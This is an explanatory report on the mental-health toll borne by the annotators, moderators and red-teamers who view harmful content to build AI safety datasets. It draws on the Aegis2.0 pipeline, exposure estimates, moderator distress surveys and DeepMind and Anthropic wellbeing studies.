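# Protecting the people who view harmful content to build AI safety datasets

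## Who sees harmful content when a safety dataset is made?

A safety dataset is a collection of labelled examples that AI developers use to train filters to recognise harmful content, to train chatbots to refuse abusive or dangerous requests, and to test whether the training worked. A label might record that a message threatens somebody, that a reply explains how to make a weapon, or that a text looks alarming but is harmless. The examples have to resemble what the safeguards are meant to stop, so they include hate speech, graphic violence, encouragement to suicide and the sexual abuse of children. People read, watch, label and sometimes write this material.

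Their jobs are collectively called content work. Some work directly for AI companies and social media platforms, many work for outsourcing firms known as vendors, and others take individual tasks on crowdsourcing sites. Most research on the effects of this work concerns content moderators, who decide whether users' posts break a platform's rules, and it links their jobs to trauma symptoms and depression. Content workers are hard to protect because the dataset often has to record human reactions to the material.

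### One dataset from start to finish

*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 34,248 text samples built at the chip company NVIDIA to train filters for chatbots. The prompts came from four earlier collections, including dialogues from the AI company Anthropic and "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards. People had therefore written and read much of the material before the project began, and a count of those who viewed it during the project would leave out these earlier writers and readers.

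The team then needed both dangerous and safe replies. They ran the prompts through Mistral-7B, an older open model, and found on inspecting the output that it complied with many harmful requests. Newer models mostly refuse, so a team that wants harmful replies from a well-guarded model needs red-teamers. These people deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness, and they read the reply to each attempt. The NVIDIA team also had a second model write 5,200 polite refusals and automatically marked them all safe. People labelled the remaining 29,048 samples.

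Whoever writes the labelling rules has to read enough harmful material to know what each label should cover. The Aegis2.0 rules had twelve core categories of harm, with definitions, exclusions and lists of hard examples, plus a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous text. Annotators could describe anything that fitted no category in their own words, and the team later sorted those notes into nine further categories, such as malware and manipulation. One reason to use people at this stage is that they can notice hazards nobody has listed. The instructions also told annotators to watch for cues such as "does the text make you feel uncomfortable", so their own discomfort played a small part in the labelling.

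Twelve safety annotators (people who label, rate or rank material for a safety dataset) labelled the Aegis2.0 samples. At least three labelled each sample, without seeing one another's answers. Several are used because the rules don't settle every case. TSPA, the Trust & Safety Professional Association, notes that even knowledgeable labellers have to make judgment calls on edge cases, and that their own experience influences those calls. Agreement among the Aegis2.0 annotators was about 74%.

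A majority vote settled disagreements over whether a dialogue was safe, which spared people from viewing it again. Other teams have people review difficult items again. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), where the researchers were their own annotators, software flagged items with large discrepancies and people reviewed them a second time. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts first labelled the same 50 samples, then discussed the ambiguous cases until they reached consensus.

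Auditing means more people read or reread the same text. The Aegis2.0 project leads reread at least 15% of completed items, and often 20% or 30%, to check for three-way agreement. They sent corrections to the annotators with short explanations. Between batches, the annotators had a full working day to review their own labels.

Testing the trained filter required people to view less new content, because Ghosh and colleagues set aside 1,984 samples and had a computer compare the filter's answers with the existing labels. Chatbot tests are harder to automate this way, since each new model writes new replies. For *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators scored the safety and helpfulness of the replies that three versions of each model gave to 30 prompts.

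Human re-labelling can change many labels yet improve a filter only slightly. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people re-label prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset whose training portion GPT-4 had largely generated. The label flipped between safe and harmful on 27.5% of the prompts, but training on the human labels raised the filter's average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, only from 0.800 to 0.811. In Aegis2.0, people were the weaker source of labels for replies. Its annotators judged whole dialogues to keep the task manageable, so they could mark a dialogue "unsafe" even if it was a vile question followed by a proper refusal. Three language models voted on the replies separately, and without their votes the filter's F1 on one test of replies fell from 0.753 to 0.511.

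### Moderators, annotators and red-teamers

A moderator makes decisions about posts, a safety annotator labels data for a dataset, and a red-teamer tries to make a model fail. The same person may do all three jobs. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content workers in the summer of 2023 and found that 25 did more than one of these jobs. Twenty of the 51 moderators also labelled data, and four of the nine red-teamers did all three. One red-teamer described having to generate "the worst of the worst of the Internet" and then test, moderate and sift it. The sample is small and came through company contacts, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

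When this work is crowdsourced, it also involves people whom *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) calls task designers. They write the instructions, choose the items and decide whether a warning appears first. They may see only a sample of the items they send out.

Moderators also produce training data, though they aren't called annotators. *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes this process at Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram. Posts that a new classifier can't label with confidence go to human reviewers, and each decision they make is used to train it. By late 2024 Meta was using every reviewer decision this way. As the classifiers improved, the company moved its reviewers towards severe, novel and complicated posts. Qian and colleagues describe the same shift in crowdwork, where automation takes over routine labelling and leaves the sensitive items to people.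 Automation can therefore reduce the number of items a person sees while making the average item worse.

Meta (2026) has since announced a larger role for AI in reviewing graphic content, with experts training and overseeing the systems. Those experts still have to look at some of this content, because Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying the model, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that staff told the Guardian some remaining teams are half their former size. Meta disputes their account of a broken system and says its AI makes fewer mistakes than people do.

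### Counting the exposures

An exposure is one person's viewing of harmful content. For the labelling stage the sum is simple:

harmful viewings = items × raters per item × harmful share

If 40% of the items in a 50,000-item dataset turn out to be harmful and three annotators rate each item, they would view harmful content 60,000 times in total (50,000 × 3 × 0.4). Thirty annotators sharing the work equally would see 2,000 harmful items each. Each would make 5,000 judgments in all. At 60 judgments an hour, that would take about 83 hours, or two full working weeks, with a harmful item every two and a half minutes on average.

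Aegis2.0 was a smaller dataset with a heavier load per person. Its annotators supplied 86,736 labels, and the majority verdict was "unsafe" for 15,012 of the 29,048 samples they labelled, or 52%. That comes to roughly 45,000 harmful viewings, about 3,700 for each of twelve people over six months. (Twelve was the average team size, so individual totals will have varied.)

Hiring more annotators lowers the number of viewings per person but not the total. To lower the total, a team has to cut one of the three terms. The number of raters per item looks like the easiest to cut, at least for some tasks. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three trained experts judged every model response against a specific written standard and agreed unanimously on 97.88% before any discussion. Any one of them would have given the same final label on those responses, so the other two viewings can have changed the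 label for at most about 2% of responses. With agreement at 74%, as in Aegis2.0, dropping raters would affect many more labels. A team could measure its own agreement rate by having three raters label a pilot batch.

The formula undercounts harmful viewings because it leaves out the people who wrote or collected the examples and everyone who rechecked them. An audit of 15% of the hypothetical dataset would add another 3,000 harmful viewings, mostly for the leads. The formula also gives a racial slur and a video of a killing the same weight, although the video is worse to view.

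### What the harms are called and how researchers measure them

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is the most strictly defined condition in this field. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The person must then have at least one intrusion symptom, at least one form of avoidance, two or more negative changes in belief or mood, and two or more changes in arousal, such as constant watchfulness or broken sleep. The symptoms must last more than a month and cause significant distress or disrupt ordinary life. *Highlights of Changes from DSM-IV to DSM-5* reprints the criteria in full.

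The manual counts other kinds of exposure besides direct danger, including "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events. Its example is police officers who repeatedly deal with child abuse. A note excludes anything seen through electronic media, television, films or pictures, unless the exposure is work-related. Watching killings on a screen can therefore qualify for a moderator who does it as a job, but not for someone who watches the same clips at home. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) shows that the current revision, DSM-5-TR, keeps this exception. It is less clear how far the exception covers AI work, because a chatbot's invented torture scene is not obviously a detail of an actual event. A worker might suffer over such text and still fall outside the definition.

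Intrusions are unwanted, involuntary memories or images of the content. They are a symptom of PTSD, but many people without the disorder have them too. Secondary traumatic stress refers to trauma symptoms caused by contact with other people's suffering rather than by danger to oneself. Since DSM-5, a severe case in a content worker may also meet the criteria for PTSD. Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a sense of getting little done, after long stress at work. Quotas and bad management can cause it even without traumatic material. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values. It is a particular concern for red-teamers, who have to think up the abuse themselves.

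Studies measure psychological effects in different ways, and their results aren't interchangeable. A symptom questionnaire asks people to rate their own symptoms, adds up the ratings and treats a total above a cut-off as a probable case. In a diagnostic interview, a trained clinician decides with the person whether each criterion applies. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used both on the same 19 American moderators. Five scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, and the interviewers diagnosed one. A mood scale such as PANAS, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, has people rate how well twenty words like "upset" or "enthusiastic" describe how they feel now or have felt lately. It can detect a change over an afternoon of labelling, but it has no cut-off for any disorder, so a worse mood score doesn't show that someone has PTSD.

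### Ranking the protections

Occupational-safety specialists rank protections in an order called the hierarchy of controls. Removing a hazard comes first and equipping the worker to withstand it comes last, because measures near the top don't depend on people remembering to follow them. The table sorts the main protections for content workers by this hierarchy.

| Level | Effect | Protections in content work |
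|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Nobody views the item | Automatic matching of known files; labelling by a model with no human check |
| Substitute it | Something milder takes its place | Synthetic examples instead of real ones |
| Engineer it down | The item arrives in weaker form, or fewer items arrive | Blurring, greyscale, muted sound, hidden faces; models that label first and pass on only doubtful cases |
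| Limit it by rules | Policy governs who sees what, and for how long | Ethics review, warnings, consent forms, caps on hours, rotas, labour standards for vendors |
| Equip the person | The worker copes better | Resilience training, counselling, playing Tetris after viewing to disrupt visual flashbacks |

File matching is the clearest case of software removing the need for a person to view harmful content. As TSPA's *Common Automation Models* explains, software converts a file that someone has already judged illegal or abusive into a short string of characters, called a hash, and checks new uploads against a database of hashes. People don't have to view copies of a known file, but someone still has to view a new file before its hash can be added.

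Some of the other placements are arguable. Synthetic examples belong under substitution only if they are easier to read than real ones, and convincing machine-written hate speech may not be. A blur that workers have to switch off to meet a quota works more like a rule than like engineering. The table has no row for lawsuits, which compensate people after the damage and give employers a reason to adopt the measures listed.

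For Aegis2.0, NVIDIA asked for volunteers, had them sign an acknowledgement of the adult content and held regular one-to-one meetings to check that they were still comfortable. These measures are rules and personal support, from the bottom two rows, and each annotator who stayed still had to read about 3,700 unsafe dialogues. Crowdworkers often lack even these protections. Qian and colleagues point out that resilience programmes and workplace therapy rarely extend to people who take on tasks one at a time.

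## How badly does content moderation affect mental health?

Content moderators report a lot of distress in surveys. Roughly a quarter to a half, depending on the sample and the questionnaire, score high enough that a clinician would want to check them for PTSD or depression. Fewer received a diagnosis in the one study that included clinical interviews. None of the main studies measured people's mental health before they took the job, so it is hard to say how much of the distress the work causes.

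### Questionnaires and interviews

The most detailed assessment comes from Gauthier and colleagues, who studied two samples. For the first, they surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, reached through contractors of a major technology company. Most were men in their twenties or early thirties with a degree, and most earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less. They spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and about two thirds had moderated content involving the physical or sexual abuse of children. In the two weeks before the survey, they had an average of 13 work-related intrusions.

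The second sample was 45 people around Seattle. Only 19 were moderators, and they spent 4.7 hours a day on distressing material. The other 26 labelled data or did technical support, and didn't expect to see anything distressing at work. The two groups were similar in age, education, pay and working hours. Interviewers in doctoral-level clinical training, supervised by licensed psychologists, assessed everyone twice, three months apart.

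| Measure | Cut-off | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 27.5 out of 80 | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 10 out of 27 | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms | 8 out of 32 | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 8 out of 40 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
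| Current PTSD, interview | Clinical criteria | No interviews | 5.3% (1 person) | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | Clinical criteria | No interviews | 15.8% (3 people) | 0% |

For the PTSD questionnaire, people rate 20 symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 to 4. For depression, they rate nine symptoms from 0 to 3. The physical symptoms include headaches and stomach trouble, which often accompany stress. Among the 90 international moderators who reported a trauma that meets the clinical definition, 47.8% scored above the PTSD cut-off, compared with 25.9% of the whole sample.

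A score above a cut-off is not a diagnosis. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) explains that clinicians use these questionnaires to decide who needs a fuller examination. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that 10 in every 100 moderators have PTSD, and that a questionnaire picks up 8 of them but also flags a fifth of the 90 who don't have it. That makes 26 positive results, about the rate in both of these samples, of which 18 would be false alarms. The questionnaire also covers trauma from any part of a person's life, so a high score may reflect a car crash or an assault rather than the job.

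This helps explain the gap between the American moderators' questionnaire and interview results. Interviews can miss cases, though. Gonzalez and Matias warn that people may resist a diagnosis because they fear stigma or trouble at work. Comparisons between screening rates and estimates for the general population are also unreliable. Gauthier and colleagues compare their screening rates with international estimates that 0.2% to 8.4% of people have PTSD in a given year, but those estimates are of people who meet the criteria for the disorder, not people who score above a cut-off.

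The large group difference in PTSD severity also needs careful interpretation. In interviews, the American moderators had worse symptoms than the comparison group, with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart (*d* = 1.50). Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large. But the averages were 5.61 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 80, so the typical moderator had few symptoms. Much of the gap also comes from the scoring. Interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified because their work counted as one, but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group did, and the other 25 automatically scored zero. On the questionnaire, 17 of the 26 reported a qualifying trauma, and the two groups' PTSD scores didn't differ reliably.

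The depression results don't have this problem, but they rest on very few people. Three moderators had a current mood disorder and nobody in the comparison group did, which Gauthier and colleagues report as eight times the risk. If three of the 45 people have a disorder, all three would be among the 19 moderators by chance about 7% of the time. Eleven moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven people in the comparison group, but some of those episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed on depression, but moderators still scored higher on interview-rated PTSD symptoms, at 4.28 points against 0.58.

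A moderator can become seriously ill even when the average is this low. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a 35-year-old woman who came to their psychiatric clinic in Barcelona after five years as a moderator. She had no psychiatric history. Her job had involved images of sexual assault and child abuse, and for a year she had had daily panic attacks, along with intrusive images, insomnia and nightmares. She feared intensely for her son's safety but also avoided him. Her symptoms made it harder for her to work. Therapy and the antidepressant sertraline helped somewhat, but most of the symptoms persisted.

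The psychiatrists diagnosed PTSD and argued that the timing and content of her symptoms pointed to her work. A single case can't show how often such work causes PTSD, but this one shows that the disorder can be severe and hard to treat in someone exposed to trauma only on a screen.

### Two surveys of general distress

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that provides moderation for the entertainment industry. Most were in Asia, and most of the rest were in North America.

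The main measure was the CORE-10, on which people rate ten items about the past week from 0 to 4. The items cover anxiety, low mood, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk of self-harm. A total of 10 or less is normal, 13 or more suggests depression, and 25 or more means severe distress. The moderators averaged 10.69, a third scored at least 13, and 24.4% had moderate-to-severe distress. On a separate wellbeing scale that runs from 7 to 35, 28.8% had low scores (19.5 or less).

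The high response rate limits how wrong these figures can be for that company. The true rate of moderate-to-severe distress would be about 20% if none of the 40 people who didn't answer had it, and about 40% if all of them did.

Spence's group had earlier run an anonymous online survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, advertised through professional networks and social media. In that survey, 34.6% of moderators had moderate-to-severe distress, and only 6.9% scored in the healthy range, compared with 24.4% at the company. One likely explanation is that distressed people are more willing to answer a survey about distress. The anonymous respondents also had more exposure to the work, as 41% saw distressing content daily, compared with 29% at the company, and they had been moderators for more than four years on average, compared with less than two.

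Whether 24.4% is high depends on the comparison. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2% of students scored in the same range, so the moderators were somewhat worse off than students. They also cite a general-population average of 4.7 on the CORE-10, less than half the moderators' score. Other researchers put that average at 9.9, which would make the moderators at this company close to typical.

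Half of the 89 people who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Spence and DeMarco found this surprising, and suggest that the company's tailored support service for moderators might explain it. Customer support may also be an unpleasant job itself. If so, the comparison group in Seattle, which included support workers, was more distressed than most employees, so the comparison understates how much worse off moderators are than people in ordinary jobs.

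About two thirds of the moderators had used the company's wellbeing service. Those who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who didn't, but no less distress and no better wellbeing. Still, 60% said it made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. A one-off survey can't show whether the service works, because people who feel worse have more reason to seek help, which would mask any benefit.

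Worry about confidentiality was much more clearly linked to mental health. Around 31% of the moderators were at least somewhat worried that what they told the service would not stay private, and they had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing than the others. Distress may make people more suspicious, but interviews with moderators in Africa suggest that the worry is sometimes justified.

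Spence and DeMarco also asked how people dealt with stress. People who tackled problems directly, for example by making a plan, had less distress, while those who coped through avoidance, such as denial or substance use, had more. The paper first reports that emotion-focused coping, such as seeking comfort from other people, went with lower distress, but later reports that it went with higher distress, so it isn't safe to draw a lesson from that result.

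### Higher distress among African moderators

The worst scores come from a survey that didn't recruit through employers. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 people recruited through online groups of African moderators. Nearly all had worked on TikTok or on Meta's platforms, and 83 had left the job. The average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the average at Spence and DeMarco's company. Just over a third had severe distress.

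Abdelkadir and colleagues also report that 55% had "moderate to severe" distress, but this isn't comparable with the 24.4% because the studies grouped scores differently. Abdelkadir and colleagues counted only scores from about 20 upwards and treated "moderate" as a separate, lower band, while Spence and DeMarco put everyone above the mild range into one group. It is fairer to compare the averages.

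Leaving the job didn't seem to bring relief. Among people who had worked on TikTok, the 34 former moderators scored 21.1 on average, compared with 17.2 for the 44 current ones. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't, after adjustment for other factors, so unemployment may be part of the reason. Some may also have left because they were already unwell. Several described lasting fear, flashbacks and withdrawal from their families. One father said he kept away from his partner and small daughter because he feared that talking about what he had seen would harm them.

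The inclusion of former workers explains only part of the gap with the company survey, in which everyone was still employed. Current TikTok moderators still scored 6.5 points higher than the moderators in that survey. Recruitment probably explains some of this too, because unions helped to distribute the survey of African moderators and people with grievances are more likely to join a union. But the African sample's exposure was also heavier, with two thirds seeing distressing material several times a day.

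### Exposure or the workplace?

Researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from the content itself. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who saw distressing content every day scored 4.68 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than monthly, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job. Abdelkadir and colleagues asked about frequency on a scale with seven levels, from rarely to several times a day. Each step up was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, a difference of 5.4 points between the lowest and highest levels.

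There is some evidence from people who weren't moderators that viewing violent content harms mental health. After the attacks of October 7, 2023, *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring* asked a panel of Israelis how many gory videos of the events they had watched. Each step up in the number watched was associated with 25.9% higher odds of PTSD, after adjusting for age, sex, socioeconomic status and religiosity. However, people who were already badly affected may have watched more.

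Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between symptoms and the hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content. Negative thoughts were by far the best predictor of symptoms. In the international sample, an increase of one standard deviation in negative thoughts was associated with an increase of 0.67 standard deviations in PTSD symptoms and 0.74 in depression. For daily hours, the figures were 0.09 and 0.10. Stress, avoidance and distress about intrusions also predicted symptoms, and moderators who thought their workplace took wellness seriously were less depressed.

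The anonymous survey provides more direct evidence that the workplace matters. After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, people with daily exposure scored 3.35 points higher on distress than those exposed less than monthly. This difference fell to 1.07 points and was no longer statistically significant once the model also included whether people talked to colleagues about upsetting material, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Adding exposure to the model had explained less than 3% more of the variation in distress, while adding the three workplace questions explained another 23%.

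These results conflict less than they seem to, mostly because the two studies compared different people. Spence and DeMarco's sample ranged from people who never saw distressing content to people who saw it daily. Scores differed almost entirely between those who saw it daily and everyone else. People who saw it weekly or monthly scored only about 0.2 points above those who saw it less often. Most of the moderators Gauthier and colleagues surveyed would belong in the daily group. The most common answer was two hours of exposure a day in the international sample and three in the American one. Their analysis therefore mostly compared people with a fair amount of daily exposure to people with somewhat more. It could miss a large difference between daily and occasional exposure, or between three hours a day and eight.

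Gauthier and colleagues also think that employers' limits on viewing time may have narrowed the range of hours in their study, and that a stronger relationship with symptoms might appear at longer hours. Their result therefore doesn't suggest that such limits are unnecessary, because people working under an effective limit will show little relation between hours and symptoms.

The workplace results also have weaknesses. Adjusting for the workplace questions reduced the exposure difference in the anonymous survey from 3.35 to 1.07 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure ran from −1.41 to 3.55. That range includes the original 3.35, so exposure may have mattered as much as before. It is also unclear whether this adjustment is right. If the teams with the worst content also happen to have the worst managers, adjustment removes a misleading association. But if the content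 itself makes people withdraw from their colleagues, and the isolation then makes them ill, adjustment hides part of the harm that the content does. The researchers acknowledge that feeling bad about breaks may be a symptom of distress rather than a cause.

The same problem affects negative thinking, even more seriously. The questionnaire that measures it has statements like "I'm a loser", and somebody who is depressed will agree with many of them. Negative beliefs are also among the symptoms of PTSD. One would expect a strong correlation between two questionnaires that partly measure the same thing. Negative thoughts did predict symptoms three months later, but that analysis didn't account for how ill people were at the start, so people who were depressed at both points would have produced the same result.

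Workplace culture had a coefficient of −0.16 for depression in the international sample, compared with 0.10 for daily hours. Only the first was statistically significant, but the two are fairly close in size. Culture didn't predict PTSD symptoms in either sample, and none of the work-related measures predicted anything at the three-month follow-up. That follow-up covered only about 40 people, so it could have missed all but large effects.

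Distressing content probably causes the intrusive memories, while working conditions affect whether people recover from them. In the international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had worse symptoms of both PTSD and depression. Many African moderators can't tell anyone, because their contracts forbid it. All 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed also distrusted the company's counselling, and several described private conversations reaching their managers. Moderators with the same intrusive memories would probably do better if they had a colleague to talk to and a counsellor they could trust. None of these studies tested this directly, which would require comparing how much harm the same exposure does in supportive and unsupportive workplaces.

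A rough estimate from the African survey is that the difference between rare and constant exposure accounted for at most 5.4 points. The gap between current TikTok moderators in Africa and the moderators at Spence and DeMarco's company was larger, at 6.5 points, even though 29% of the company's moderators saw distressing content daily, so the two groups' exposure differed by much less than rare and constant exposure do. If that estimate is about right, exposure explains some of the gap, and working conditions, recruitment and other differences between the samples explain a good deal of it.

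### Who the samples leave out

Employers controlled access to several of these samples. At Spence and DeMarco's company, trust and safety staff passed the survey link to the moderators, and the company doesn't want the data shared, so other researchers can't check the analysis. Gauthier and colleagues recruited partly through contractors, and Microsoft paid for the research, although it had no role in the design or analysis. Companies that let psychologists question their moderators probably treat moderators better than companies that refuse. Moderators who doubt that their answers will stay private may also play down their symptoms. Both effects would lead these studies to underestimate the harm.

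Surveys of current employees may also miss the people who were hurt most, because they may have already quit. In the anonymous survey, time in the job was unrelated to distress. This could mean that harm doesn't build up over the years, or that the people who couldn't bear the work left. The higher scores of former TikTok moderators fit the second explanation, but a sample of 34 people is too small to confirm it.

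Samples recruited outside companies probably overstate distress. People who answer an advertisement about moderators' mental health, or who belong to a moderators' union, are likely to be more distressed than average. So are people examined for psychiatric reports in lawsuits, because they are seeking compensation. The 20% to 40% range at Spence and DeMarco's company is therefore the best available estimate of how common marked distress is among current moderators, but it covers only one employer, whose moderators mostly saw distressing content less than once a day.

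The questionnaires may also work less well in some of the countries where moderators live. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 papers that tested questionnaires for related occupations such as nursing and social work. Researchers had tested the most popular burnout scale in 32 countries, but a leading scale for secondary traumatic stress in only five. The secondary traumatic stress scale was written for clinicians who treat traumatised clients, and it assumes that workers have some choice over their cases, which many moderators don't. The researchers in the Spence surveys used their own secondary trauma scale, which has no clinical cut-off. There is stronger support for using the CORE-10 in Africa, because earlier research in Kenya found that the longer questionnaire it comes from was acceptable there.

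Almost all the evidence comes from studies that assessed moderators only once. The exceptions are the three-month follow-up in Seattle and *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, which tracked moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs for 18 months while they used a resilience programme. The 2026 survey improved on earlier work by including former moderators and recruiting participants outside companies, but it also assessed people only once and had no comparison group from another job. Gauthier and colleagues want researchers to assess moderators when they start the job and follow them until they leave. Continuing for a year or two after that would also show whether people recover.

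## Are annotators and red-teamers harmed in the same way?

Annotators and red-teamers seem to be harmed in partly the same way, though there is little evidence. Both read disturbing material, and workers in both roles describe bad sleep and unwanted thoughts. Red-teamers also have to think up the abuse themselves, and some feel guilty about being good at it.

There is much less evidence about annotators and red-teamers than about moderators. AI companies ran short surveys of their own workers in 2021 and 2022, and a survey in 2023 included nine red-teamers. None of this research used diagnostic interviews or clinical questionnaires, so it can't show how many annotators or red-teamers have PTSD or depression.

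### Two surveys at DeepMind

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), from the Google-owned lab DeepMind, describes tests of ways to make a language model less abusive. About 50 annotators judged whether passages written by the model were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The detoxified models rarely wrote anything toxic, so the researchers added passages that a toxicity classifier had scored highly. This made the comparison between models more informative, but it also gave the annotators more abuse to read. To protect them, the team capped high-scoring passages at 30% of the total.

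The annotators were contractors on Google's internal labelling platform, paid for the time they worked rather than per passage. They had about an hour of training, which included a module on wellbeing. They could mix this task with others that had no toxic content, or drop it, as some did.

The researchers asked annotators whether the task was affecting their wellbeing more than similar tasks without negative language, first after 100 judgments and then roughly every 2 hours and 45 minutes. Based on each person's most negative answer, 62.3% said the task had affected them more (30.2% "much more" and 32.1% "a bit more"), 26.4% said about the same, and 11.3% said less. Anyone who quit before reaching 100 judgments wouldn't have seen the question.

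A year later the lab reported a far lower figure. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats. In one task, people saw a single rule and tried to get the chatbot to break it, a simple form of red-teaming. In another, people read finished conversations and judged whether the chatbot had broken a rule. After tasks that involved rules about harm, the researchers asked participants nearly the same question about wellbeing. Participants reported a worse effect than similar work in 12 of 533 surveys from the red-teaming task (2.3%) and 13 of 209 from the rating task (6.2%).

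It would be easy to conclude that red-teaming is almost harmless, or that DeepMind had solved the problem in a year. But the 62.3% is a share of people, each represented by their worst answer, while the 2.3% is a share of completed surveys. Someone who answers many times has many chances to give a bad answer. If every survey has a chance *p* of a negative answer, and the answers are independent, the chance that a person gives at least one in *k* surveys is:

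1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 2.3% and ten surveys per person, the chance of at least one positive response is 1 − 0.977^10, or about 21%. Conversely, if the annotators in 2021 had each answered ten times, a 9.3% chance per survey would have been enough to produce the 62.3%. The gap between the studies would then be fourfold instead of 27-fold.

Ten is an invented number, because neither paper reports how many surveys a typical person completed. The answers are also unlikely to be independent, since someone who finds the work upsetting one day will probably find it upsetting the next. If so, the 12 negative answers came from fewer people than the formula implies.

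The Sparrow team also let people answer that they hadn't seen any harmful language. In two pilots of the red-teaming task, 106 of the 120 people gave that answer. In the conversations used for training, people judged that Sparrow and its earlier versions had broken the rules on hate and harassment in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the rule. Most red-teaming attempts therefore produced nothing nasty except what the red-teamer had typed. The team also classed pretending to be human as a harm, so some of the 533 surveys may have followed conversations with nothing upsetting in them.

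Glaese and colleagues were surprised by the low figure. They suggest that mixing harmful topics with harmless ones and letting people skip tasks without penalty helped, but they didn't test this. They also limited how many examples of each harm they would collect and how often one person could see certain harms. They raised the limits for a harm only if people didn't report being affected by it.

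One red-teamer commented, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and added that they didn't believe them. The team then changed the instructions to say it understood that the conversations might not reflect people's real views. Another person pointed out that being asked to consider a topic could be upsetting, even with the option to skip it. Raters had to read a conversation before they could decide that they didn't want to read it, which may be why they reported worse effects than red-teamers did.

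### Anthropic surveyed the reviewers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger exercise at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers asked 324 American crowdworkers to make a chatbot say offensive and harmful things, and collected 38,961 attacks. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave the company twice as many chances to catch a failure, but workers had to read eight replies in a four-turn conversation.

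About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The researchers estimated that workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so people in this group would have spent up to about 60 hours each on average. A survey that gave every worker equal weight would mostly describe people who had done very little red-teaming.

The company warned workers about the content and told them to choose topics within their tolerance for risk. It also suggested taking walks, talking to a friend over tea and setting limits on their time. Letting workers choose their topics probably spared them a good deal of distress. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common subjects, while child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were less common. If workers avoided those subjects because they were distressing, the safety data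 had fewer examples of some of the worst material, and a company that needs those examples has to assign them to somebody.

Other workers then rated how successful the 1,000 sampled attacks were, with three reviewers for each attack. Ganguli and colleagues considered this the riskier job because the reviewers had to read conversations they hadn't written. They gave the reviewers more protection than most red-teamers had. Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, could preview a conversation and skip it, and shared a chat channel with one another and the research team. Most red-teamers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, although the trust-and-safety professionals the company consulted had advised paying for time. Some red-teamers responded to the piece rate by reusing one template to ask for an insulting term for one group after another.

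The published mood survey covers only the reviewing work. Fifteen reviewers gave 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 0.16 for hostile, compared with 1.73 for attentive and 0.92 for inspired. Reviewers also commented that the tasks were fun.

These averages suggest that most reviewers were fine most of the time, but a few could still have felt terrible. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses adds up to about 15 points, which could come from 15 responses of mild upset or four at or near the top of the scale. The survey was optional and the researchers sent it out by hand, so responses came in irregularly. People who disliked the work could also have stopped doing it without responding.

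The paper also reports, based on "surveys and informal feedback", that the red-teamers enjoyed their task and had no significant negative emotions, but it gives no figures for this group. The most useful mood scores would be those of the roughly 50 people who wrote most of the attacks.

### Hours, sleep and support

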